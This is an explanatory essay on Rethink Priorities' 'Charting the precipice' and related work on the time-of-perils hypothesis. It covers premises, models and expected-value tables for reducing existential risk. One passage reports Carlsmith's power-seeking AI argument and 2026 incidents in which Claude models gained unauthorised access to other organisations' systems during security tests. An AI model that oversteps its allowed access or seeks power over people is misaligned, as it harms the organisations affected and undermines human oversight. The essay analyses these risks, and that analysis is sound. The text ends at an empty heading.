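# Rethink Priorities' "Charting the precipice": the time of perils and the value of reducing existential risk

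## The question the report set out to answer

"Charting the precipice" is an October 2023 report by David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. It examines an argument for prioritizing the prevention of a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its prospects above all other causes. The argument is roughly that the danger is high now, mostly because of artificial intelligence. If humanity gets through this period, AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers gave it will keep the danger very low, and a safe humanity has an immensely long and valuable future. Bernard concludes that the argument may require many controversial premises, and that it is reasonable to assign its conclusion a low probability. Anyone who justifies the work by this argument alone would have to base the decision on probabilities below 1%. Bernard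 did not set out to debunk the argument, and he does not defend a probability for any single premise.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Extinction risk is narrower and includes only the risk of dying out. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even though people would still be alive.

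The argument also depends on expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. A large enough benefit can therefore make up for any drop in its probability. If surviving the next few centuries makes a million years of civilisation possible, a tiny improvement in the odds of survival can look better than a certain benefit to people alive today.

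Bernard's report belongs to the CURVE sequence, short for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". The opening post, Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, sets out the team's two aims. The team wanted to consider alternatives to maximising expected value when choosing between causes, and to test whether people who do maximise expected value must put existential risk above everything else. Two of the reports bear on the time of perils. Bernard's supplies the premises and contains no simulation. In the other, Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, Arvo Muñoz Morán calculates the value of reducing extinction risk in twenty scenarios.

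### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), notes that people usually trace the idea of a time of perils to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan imagined a sequence that might play out on many planets. Life evolves, intelligence follows, and then a species discovers science and with it the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations place limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

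In 1984, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to care so much about which of the two happens. He asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while there would be no later generations after the second. Parfit later described the present as the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time.

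Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combined these ideas and put numbers on them. Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that this cannot go on for long. He expects the dangerous period to last at most a few centuries, because by then humanity will either have reduced the risk to a sustainable level or have destroyed itself. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. His argument rests on the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period.

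### The base model

People who argue informally for work on existential risk often rely on what Ord called the trivial model, which multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the probability that nothing prevents this. Because that value is immense, even a small increase in the probability seems extremely valuable. Tom Adamczewski objected to this model in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), a manuscript he signed as Thomas M. Sittler. The probability has to account for every danger between now and utopia, and it is easy to use only this century's risk by mistake. The model also assigns no value to partial success, such as surviving a thousand centuries and then dying out.

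The alternative is to add up the value of the future one century at a time. Ord devised such a model in unpublished work, Adamczewski developed it, and Thorstad extended it, first in the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and then in the journal article. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that there is no further value after extinction.

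The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum over all centuries:

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of extinction this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the same expected future as before, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival times what survival brings:

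f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels, so the gain doesn't depend on the starting risk. If r = 20% and f = 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk started at 2%, the same effort would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth fifty centuries, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. The largest possible gain is one century, which comes from removing all of this century's risk (f = 1). That raises the expected future from four centuries to five in the first case and from 49 to 50 in the second.

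Riley Harris's *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford describes the intuition that if risk is high, there is not much future to save, and if risk is low, there is not much risk to remove. Adamczewski quotes Ord as seeing "no sweet spot" between high and low risk.

A century of human life is very valuable, so existential risk work could still be very good under this result. But it is no longer guaranteed to beat everything else regardless of how little it achieves. In Thorstad's example, an action that removes one trillionth of this century's risk is worth one trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

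Cutting risk from 20% to 10% is surely harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both halve the risk. But measuring the reduction in percentage points instead of as a fraction makes the work look worse when risk is high. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. Neither measure accounts for cost. If cutting a large risk by a tenth costs less than cutting a small one by a tenth, high risk does make the work more cost-effective, but the work is still worth at most one century.

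### Why high risk needs a time of perils

Thorstad challenges a pair of beliefs that many people hold together. The first is that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, which he calls existential risk pessimism. The second is that the best available ways of reducing that risk have astronomical value. Most people assume that the first belief supports the second. In the base model, the level of risk makes no difference to the value of reducing it, and in several richer models, higher risk makes reducing it less valuable. Reducing risk is worth more if centuries grow in value, but high risk makes it unlikely that anyone will survive to enjoy the growth. At 20% risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Even removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth only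 five-ninths of a century when value is constant.

What the pessimist needs is high risk now and low risk later. Suppose that the peril lasts N centuries at risk r, and that risk then drops for good to a lower level q per century. A future at the lower level is worth S = v(1 − q)/q, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds one century's value. The second part can be huge. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of getting through the rest of the peril, times the value of the safe future. Thorstad works out the results for r = 20% and f = 10%, in multiples of the present century's value:

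| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in both versions of his paper puts the case of two centuries and 0.1% at 160 centuries. That is a slip; the formula gives 16.)

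So the peril has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so does better to enjoy the time left. Adamczewski had found the same pattern earlier. If risk drops from 10% to 0.1% per century after a thousand years, halving this century's risk adds about 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected lifespan, compared with half a century if risk stays at 10%.

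Assuming a time of perils is therefore the most plausible way to hold both beliefs. But this is a strong assumption about the world, and it fits poorly with the usual case for pessimism. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless something else changes.

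### The routes Thorstad doubts

Space settlement might be that something else. A single disaster would not wipe out a species spread over many planets. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total risk of one in six. Most of the worry concerns engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and an AI able to take over the Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but they are many millennia in the future, and the table shows that a long peril lowers the value of acting now.

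The other route is an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Some economists expect pollution to rise as a society gets richer and then fall once it can afford to clean up, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could behave the same way. In his model, society divides its labour between producing consumption goods, which raises risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves labour into safety. Under suitable conditions, risk then falls exponentially towards zero.

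Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils but has two doubts. First, consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the risks pessimists fear most, from AI and bioterrorism, grow with technology. Technology cannot just replace consumption in the equations, because the safety sector also relies on technology, and safety research can be dangerous. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Second, Aschenbrenner's result describes a society that allocates its resources optimally. But safety for the whole world is a public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and pessimists themselves complain that the world has neglected it.

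Thorstad is also unpersuaded by Sagan's and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, mainly because nobody has explained how that would reduce risk so much and so quickly.

The doubts about space settlement seem strong, but it is less clear how suspicious to be of falling risk in general. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader pointed out that humanity's long survival suggests risk was low in the past. If risk has now jumped, the reader argued, the jump is the surprising part, and a later fall is not obviously less likely than permanently high risk. Another replied that the argument needs a short peril followed by very low risk, which is much more specific than a fall at some point. A third commenter objected to assuming constant risk after the peril, since even 0.01% per century makes it practically impossible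 to survive ten billion years. Thorstad answered that a real chance of surviving indefinitely requires risk to keep falling rapidly without end, and that someone has to explain what would cause this.

Whether existential risk eventually falls depends largely on where it comes from. Adamczewski observed that if a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the risk, then surviving for a very long time would be good evidence that people had dealt with them, and risk would have to fall. It need not fall if new technologies keep bringing new dangers. Thorstad called the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false" in his working paper, but "not well supported" in the journal article. The later wording fits his arguments better, since they show only that certain arguments for the hypothesis are weak.

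They also leave out the route that many people now find most convincing, in which AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in a paper. AI therefore remains the main candidate for ending the time of perils, although his argument provides no support for it.

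Bernard writes that Adamczewski, Thorstad and Muñoz Morán worked out what follows if the hypothesis is true but spent little time on whether it is. That is a little unfair to Thorstad, who devotes a large part of his article to whether the hypothesis is true, but it is accurate for the AI version. Bernard therefore asks what would have to be the case for the AI version to be true and to make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. He answers with a list of eighteen premises, which he offers as placeholders for others to correct.

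## The eighteen premises of the time-of-perils case

Bernard starts from four broad claims that he thinks would together be enough to make the case. The first is that existential risk is high now and people can reduce it. The second is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, will reduce the risk to a very low level and keep it there. The third is that humanity will then have a very long and large future that is good on balance. The fourth is that this future matters so much morally that securing it is overwhelmingly valuable. These claims are hard to evaluate, so he splits them into eighteen premises.

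High risk now:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the uses of power.
2. There are strong incentives to deploy it.
3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI.
4. Someone deploys misaligned AI, and it seeks power.
5. Some of these systems permanently disempower humanity.
6. Other risks are significant but do not wipe humanity out before aligned AI arrives.

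Risk that falls and stays low:

7. Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks.
8. It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI.
9. It stays aligned indefinitely.
10. Bad actors never control AI that does what its developers want.
11. There are no unknown unknowns.

A large, good future:

12. Aligned AI produces a lot of value.
13. The lives of humans and their descendants are good.
14. Animals' lives are not too bad.
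15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives are not too bad.
16. Humanity does not meet aliens.

A moral view that counts it:

17. The value of the world is the sum of the value of everything in it.
18. Lives count for little less, or no less, because they lie in the future.

### High risk now

The first five premises come from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

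Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. For the period up to 2070, he put 65% on such systems becoming feasible, 80% on strong incentives to build them, and 40% on aligned versions being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He then put 65% on misaligned systems seeking power and causing over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% on this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that the number was unstable, because low and high guesses for the individual steps moved it between about 1% and 40%. Bernard combines the last two steps in premise 5.

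Bernard has some doubts about the third step. He cites John Wentworth's 2020 estimate of a roughly 10% chance that alignment will happen by default, and notes that language models are good at making sense of vague instructions.

The case needs premise 4 because a misaligned system does far more damage once it is deployed. A company might deploy one anyway, since it gains from being first while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Theorists expect power-seeking to be common because more power could help a system pursue almost any goal. One of Bernard's doubts is that governments might restrict dangerous AI, as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, although cheaper computing would make this harder. He also saw little evidence in 2023 of power-seeking by publicly available models. Finally, deployed systems might be only slightly misaligned and cause a disaster from which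 humanity recovers.

Premises 1 and 2 look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2023. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how its model Claude designed small proteins that bind to drug targets, a task that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Security teams used the same model to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Uses like these create an obvious incentive to deploy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research and development. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for feasibility by 2070 now seems too low.

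The evidence on premise 4 has changed too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. All these models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the behaviour to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm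 for the sake of a narrow task. This behaviour falls some way short of seeking lasting power over people, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as very unlikely. But unauthorised access is one of Carlsmith's examples of a "warning shot", an early failure in a weaker system. Warning shots make misalignment more credible, but they also give people a chance to respond before a larger failure, which was one of his reasons for doubting this step.

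Premise 5 requires the loss of control to be permanent and total. Bernard points to a forecasting tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters thought AI was ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than a lesser catastrophe. A misaligned system might also end up like a powerful state, with its own interests but without the strength to defeat everyone else.

Premise 6 is stronger than the argument needs. Michael St Jules pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the case works even if AI is the only existential risk, so long as nothing else kills everyone first. Bernard agreed, and said he had been describing what people in the field tend to believe. The part of the premise that the argument does need could still be false, for instance if, before aligned AI arrives, engineered diseases become much easier to make than to stop.

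### Risk that falls and stays low

Some people who work on existential risk are confident about this part. Rethink Priorities quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI "blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)". He adds that even a 50% chance of reaching such a state would give civilisation a very long life expectancy. Halving the probability of such a large payoff makes little difference to the order of magnitude of its expected value.

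Thorstad's table showed that a moderate fall in risk isn't enough, so the AI in premise 7 has to nearly eliminate the other dangers. Bernard doubts that it could prevent supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts or solar flares, even if it could predict them or soften their effects. He thinks wars between great powers may be an even harder problem, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. For engineered diseases, either defences have to keep pace with attacks, and nobody can forecast whether they will, or AI has to stop people from using the diseases as weapons, which might require more surveillance than people would accept. Making AI safer may also make it less capable.

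The objection from natural dangers is the least serious of these, because Ord's estimate of their risk is already as low as the lowest risk in that table. War and deliberate attacks raise a more serious objection, because better defences give attackers a reason to improve their methods.

Premise 8 is needed because aligning one AI system doesn't stop someone else from building a misaligned one later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-In* that a dominant aligned AI could probably withstand such rivals. Bernard calls this speculative. Nobody knows how much more capable the aligned system would have to be, or what freedoms people would have to give up for its protection. Premise 8 is also in tension with premise 10, which requires that no bad actor ever controls an obedient AI. A more dominant system can suppress rivals more easily, but it would also do more harm if a terrorist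 group or a selfish elite took it over. Bernard even counts decent people who don't want to settle space as bad actors, since under their control the huge future would never come about.

Premise 9 is hard to satisfy because it must hold indefinitely. The AI has to resist people who try to corrupt it, and its goals must not drift away from humanity's as one version replaces another. Even a 1% chance of disastrous failure per century would keep the risk after the peril at or above 1% per century, a level at which Thorstad's table gives only modest values. It is also unclear whose goals the AI should keep. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, wanted it to serve impartial values instead of human ones, even if that meant human extinction.

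Premise 11 is that people, or their AI systems, will know about every existential danger and have a plan for it in time. That includes any unknown "great filter", an obstacle that stops most civilisations from lasting. If technology can advance without limit, new dangers may keep appearing, and even if it can't, there could be a few that nobody has thought of. Taken literally, the premise is almost certainly false. The case could still hold if there were some surprises and AI dealt with them quickly, but not if fatal ones kept coming. Ord puts the chance of a catastrophe from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 3% over the next century. If that rate continued, humanity could expect only about 32 more centuries, even with every known danger gone.

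### A large future worth having

Low risk makes the future long, but the case also needs premises 12 and 13 to show that it would be large and good. An AI that can prevent extinction may still be unable to settle other planets. If it answers to a broad public, people may agree that they want to survive but disagree about whether to fill space with new worlds or create digital minds. Falling birth rates could also leave far fewer people than advocates imagine. Whether those people's lives are good depends on where the neutral level of welfare lies, and on whether the improvements of the last two centuries continue.

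Animals matter to the argument because humans might take farming and wild ecosystems to other planets. There could then be so many animals that their welfare would outweigh that of humans. If most of those animals led miserable lives, a longer future could be worse than a shorter one. Bernard thinks AI could help, for example by making cultivated meat practical within a decade, but many people want food they regard as natural. He also doubts that even advanced AI could reliably improve the lives of wild animals, because ecosystems are so complex.

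The biggest estimates of the future's value depend on digital minds. They could turn energy into welfare more efficiently than biological bodies and travel through space more easily. But they have to be conscious for these estimates to hold, which is hard to establish, because an AI trained on human writing can give the right answers to a consciousness test whether or not it has any experience. If digital minds are conscious and have no rights, there will be economic pressure to exploit them, and even an AI that does exactly what people want could create unhappy digital slaves.

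Unlike the earlier premises, premises 14 and 15 can make the value of the future negative if they fail. If a future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, its expected value is 60. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead, the expected value is 20. In the comments, Bernard said he was surprised that people so rarely distinguish an empty universe from one full of suffering. He added that the difference is even greater if beings can suffer more intensely than they can feel pleasure.

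The premise about aliens matters less in practice, but it can raise or lower the value of reducing existential risk. Hostile aliens could destroy humanity. If friendly aliens with similar values would settle the same regions anyway, less value would be lost if humanity went extinct. Bernard accepted this point in the comments and admitted he was uncomfortable letting his priorities depend on it.

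### A moral view that counts it

On an additive view, a future with a billion good lives is better than one with a million equally good lives. The time-of-perils case needs an additive view because, in this case, the enormous value of reducing existential risk comes from the number of future lives. The best-known additive view is totalism, which adds up the welfare in every life that ever exists. On an average view, extra lives may bring no benefit, and on some "person-affecting" views there is nothing good about creating a happy person. Rethink Priorities treats the matter as unsettled, since every theory of population ethics has some conclusion many people find unacceptable.

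St Jules replied that rejecting totalism need not remove the large stakes. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some threshold, but they still add it up without limit. Some person-affecting views give great importance to preventing bad lives or to making sure that better-off people exist in place of worse-off ones. Even a view restricted to people alive now could assign huge value to survival if medicine or mind uploading let them live for an extremely long time, though he noted that this argument is weakened because most people seem to care much less about their distant future than about the next few years. His reply is strong for critical-level views. The other views keep the stakes large but can change what people should do. For example, some would favour speeding up AI so that people now alive get the longer lives.

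Premise 18 concerns discounting. The case would still hold if every future life were valued at 1% of a present one, because the number of future lives is so large. A discount that grows every year would undermine it, since at 1% per year a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Many philosophers reject such a discount, while many economists defend one, partly because people prefer the present.

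### Multiplying the premises

In a footnote, Bernard calculates the probability of the conclusion, assuming that all eighteen premises are necessary, equally likely and independent. If each premise has probability p, the probability that all of them are true is p^18.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all eighteen are true |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0000000015% |
| 50% | 0.00038% |
| 75% | 0.56% |
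| 90% | 15% |
| 95% | 40% |

Bernard gives only the first three cases, and his figure for 25% is 0.00000015%, which is a hundred times too high. The error doesn't affect his argument. To reach a combined probability of 1%, a person would need to be about 77% sure of each premise.

He says the results "should mean little" to readers and that the calculation is open to the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* describes this as splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying these into a tiny one. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each and arrived at about 2%. After Trump passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of success, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Silver probably hadn't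 considered how much he would need to change his mind about Trump if the first four hurdles went well.

Yudkowsky also complains that there may be routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages, and that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities did take the earlier stages into account. Kaufman wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems reasonable, since one election is little evidence about the method in general. Carlsmith lists much the same dangers, but adds that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go right.

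Correlation can make an enormous difference. Take the five premises about aligned AI lowering risk, and suppose they all depend on whether AI turns out to be powerful and easy to control. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case each premise has a 90% chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Every premise is still 50% likely on its own. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Here it is

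½ × 0.9^5 + ½ × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%

Bernard expects some correlation of this sort, because an AI that can solve the other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI. But some premises make others less likely. If alignment is very hard (premise 3), AI is less likely to stay aligned for thousands of centuries.

A more basic problem with the multiplication is that the eighteen premises can't all be true together. Premise 5 says that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which would rule out the good future in the later premises. The case needs a real chance of disempowerment that somebody can reduce, and Bernard's summary refers to a "significant chance" that misaligned AI will seek power. Carlsmith's 5% should therefore count as an estimate of the risk, the r in the earlier formula. A lower r shrinks the benefit of reducing risk without making the remaining premises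 less likely. Leaving the first five premises out of the product and giving the other thirteen a probability of 75% each raises the result from 0.56% to 2.4%.

The list of eighteen premises has some gaps. It omits the claim that people can reduce the risk, though Bernard's first main claim requires it and Carlsmith explicitly left open what anyone could do. It also omits the claim that someone will succeed in building aligned AI. Finally, the case needs a rule that connects the value of the future to what people should do, such as maximising expected value, and Bernard leaves that rule to other reports in the sequence.

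Michael Plant asked in the comments which premises were the weakest. He noted that eighteen is a lot for a philosophical argument and that Bernard had hedged a great deal. Bernard replied that only the four main claims are needed. His credence in the second was the most fragile, especially on whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought "no unknown unknowns" was the least plausible single premise, though he found it hard to say exactly what it should mean. Another reader asked whether the team would put even rough numbers on the premises. Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities said the team would be interested but had not committed, and that it would depend on funding.

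That reply makes the low total seem less inevitable. Four independent claims at 75% each have a 32% chance of all being true, although a broad claim should get a lower probability than any of the premises it contains. With the other three claims at 60% each, the total falls below 1% only if the claim about aligned AI is below about 5%. Bernard's doubts about that claim are serious, but he doesn't argue for a number that low, so his list alone doesn't establish that the probability is under 1%.

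The calculation also leaves out ways of ending the perils without AI. Bernard says that such routes, including space settlement and other advanced technologies, would add to the probability of a safe future. If the AI version had a 3% chance of being right, and some other route had a 2% chance in the cases where it was wrong, the total would be nearly 5%. But the writer Scott Alexander, whom Rethink Priorities also quotes, expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology. Adding up routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a long list of alternatives, each with a slightly generous probability, can make almost anything look likely.

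## How the path of risk changes the value of reducing it

Bernard's premises are about whether existential risk will fall and stay low. Muñoz Morán's companion report covers how much reducing the risk now would be worth if that happens. The full technical version is his *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. He picks a path for risk and a path for the value of the world, without estimating how likely either is, and calculates how much value an action that lowers the risk would add. The model includes only extinction and treats every year of survival as good, so it leaves out permanent dictatorships and futures full of suffering.

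### Yearly risk and yearly value

The base model counts in centuries and keeps risk and value constant. Muñoz Morán counts in years, because centuries are too coarse for questions such as when advanced AI will arrive, and he lets both quantities change over time. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the chance of extinction in each year, assuming humanity has survived until then, and let v₁, v₂, v₃ be the value of those years. Humanity only gets the value of the third year if it survives all three, so the chances of survival multiply:

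V = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

An action again removes a fraction f of the risk, but now it does so for P years, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. Suppose the yearly risks are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%. An action with f = 0.5 and P = 3 changes them to 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%. The value of the action is V with the new risks minus V with the old ones.

The unit of value is the world-year, one year of the world as it was in 2023. Muñoz Morán takes this to be about 8 billion people living at 85% of full health, so 0.0001 world-years equals about 680,000 years of healthy life.

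He considers four paths for risk:

- Risk stays constant.
- Risk follows the time-of-perils pattern.
- Risk is high, drops, becomes high again and then drops for good. The two risky periods are "great filters".
- Risk decays exponentially towards a floor.

There are also five paths for value, which combine with the four risk paths to make twenty scenarios. Value can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically or cubically. With cubic growth, the world is 8 times as valuable as today after one century, 27 times after two and 1,331 times after ten. Other researchers have used cubic growth to model the settlement of space, since the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. The fifth path is logistic, so growth is explosive at first but levels off at a cap.

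### What a time of perils adds

Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 0.2229% for 100 years, which gives a 20% chance of extinction over the century, and 0.01% after that. Each year humanity survives is worth one world-year. The first century has an expected value of about 89.5 world-years. Humanity has an 80% chance of reaching the safer period that follows, which lasts 9,999 years on average, so that period adds about 7,999 world-years. The expected value of the whole future is about 8,089 world-years.

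Suppose someone removes one ten-thousandth of the first year's risk. The chance of extinction that year falls by 0.0001 × 0.002229, or about one in 4.5 million. Surviving the year is worth about 8,107 world-years, slightly more than the figure above because the first year's danger has passed. The reduction is therefore worth the product of the two, about 0.0018 world-years.

If risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, the same action would be worth f × v, as in the base model, or 0.0001. The time of perils therefore makes the action about 18 times as valuable.

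Muñoz Morán's own worked example has the same risks but a much more powerful action, which halves the risk for five years. He calculates that this action is worth 28.6 world-years. He assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years, and without that limit the value would be about 45 world-years.

### What growth adds

For the main results, he sets f at 0.0001, which he considers more realistic than halving the risk. These are the values in world-years when the action lasts five years:

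| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000498 | 0.00274 | 0.025 | 0.337 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.00887 | 0.911 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.00728 | 0.737 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.000522 | 0.00312 | 0.0332 | 0.558 | 203 |

Starting from constant risk and constant value, a time of perils alone multiplies the value of reducing risk by 18, and cubic growth alone multiplies it by about 680. Together they multiply it by 110 million, because cubic growth can continue for much longer when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.01% a year, a civilisation lasts 100 centuries on average, and after 100 centuries of cubic growth the world is about a million times as valuable as now. The few civilisations that last much longer than average raise that multiple to about six million.

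Growth in value therefore accounts for most of the action's value at these settings, which are generous. Muñoz Morán calls it "quite optimistic" to suppose that the next century will be worth eight times the present one, and he mentions a much slower cubic path that someone might find the most realistic. On that path, the world would be only a third more valuable after 10,000 years, and growth would multiply the value of the action by about 1.4 instead of six million.

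Some sentences in the report don't match its table. In the text, cubic growth is worth 11 million times as much as constant growth in the time of perils, but the table implies about six million. The maximum value of an action that lasts no more than 50 years is two billion world-years in the text, but the largest 50-year figure in the table is 546,000. (An action that halved the risk for 50 years would be worth a few billion, so the author may have mixed up two values of f.) The formula for the time of perils gives results within about 2% of the table, so the table is more reliable than the text.

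### How long an action lasts

A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. With constant risk and constant value, an action is worth 0.0001 world-years if its effect lasts one year, 0.0047 if it lasts 50, and 0.030 if it lasts 500. However long the effect lasts, the action can't be worth more than about 0.045, because protection in the distant future only helps if humanity survives that long. In the time of perils, an action whose effect lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one whose effect lasts one year. Extending the effect from 50 to 500 years makes the action only a little more than twice as valuable, since most of the extra years come after the peril, when there is little risk left to remove.

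Muñoz Morán guesses that a reduction in risk rarely lasts more than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken the effects of most actions and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later anyway. He thinks some actions may reduce risk a lot for a short time and others a little for a long time, but that few reduce it a lot for a long time.

Commenting on the forum version, a reader called Arepo suggested benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as two big exceptions. If each new settlement halved the remaining risk, ten inhabited planets would face about one five-hundredth of the risk of a single planet. Muñoz Morán agreed that both could reduce risk a great deal for a long time, but thought any one project was unlikely to make major progress towards them.

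That seems right about most projects, but small chances still count in an expected value model. In the worked case, permanently halving the risk after the peril would add about 8,000 world-years. A one-in-4.4-million chance of doing so would be worth as much as the action that removes a ten-thousandth of one year's risk, but nobody knows how to tell whether a project has such a chance.

The effect of an action can also persist for less time than it seems to. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about long-run risk, imagined an action that removes all extinction risk for a decade but only delays the catastrophe by one second. With ten billion people alive, that would add 317 years of human life. The model leaves out this possibility because, in it, anyone who survives this year's danger faces only the ordinary risk next year. This is too optimistic if a dangerous technology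 is still there the next year.

Persistence also changes the effect of a second great filter. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, a perilous century is followed by 500 safe years and then another perilous century. He suggests that AI might be the first filter and a dying sun or hostile aliens later ones. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in the second filter, surviving the first is worth roughly a fifth less. In the table, the second filter reduces the value of an action whose effect lasts five years by about 18% when value is constant, though the figure in the text is about 25%. But if the effect lasts 2,000 years, the second filter raises the action's value by about 22%, from 0.312 to 0.382 world-years, because the action now reduces the risk in both filters.

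### The risk that remains after the peril

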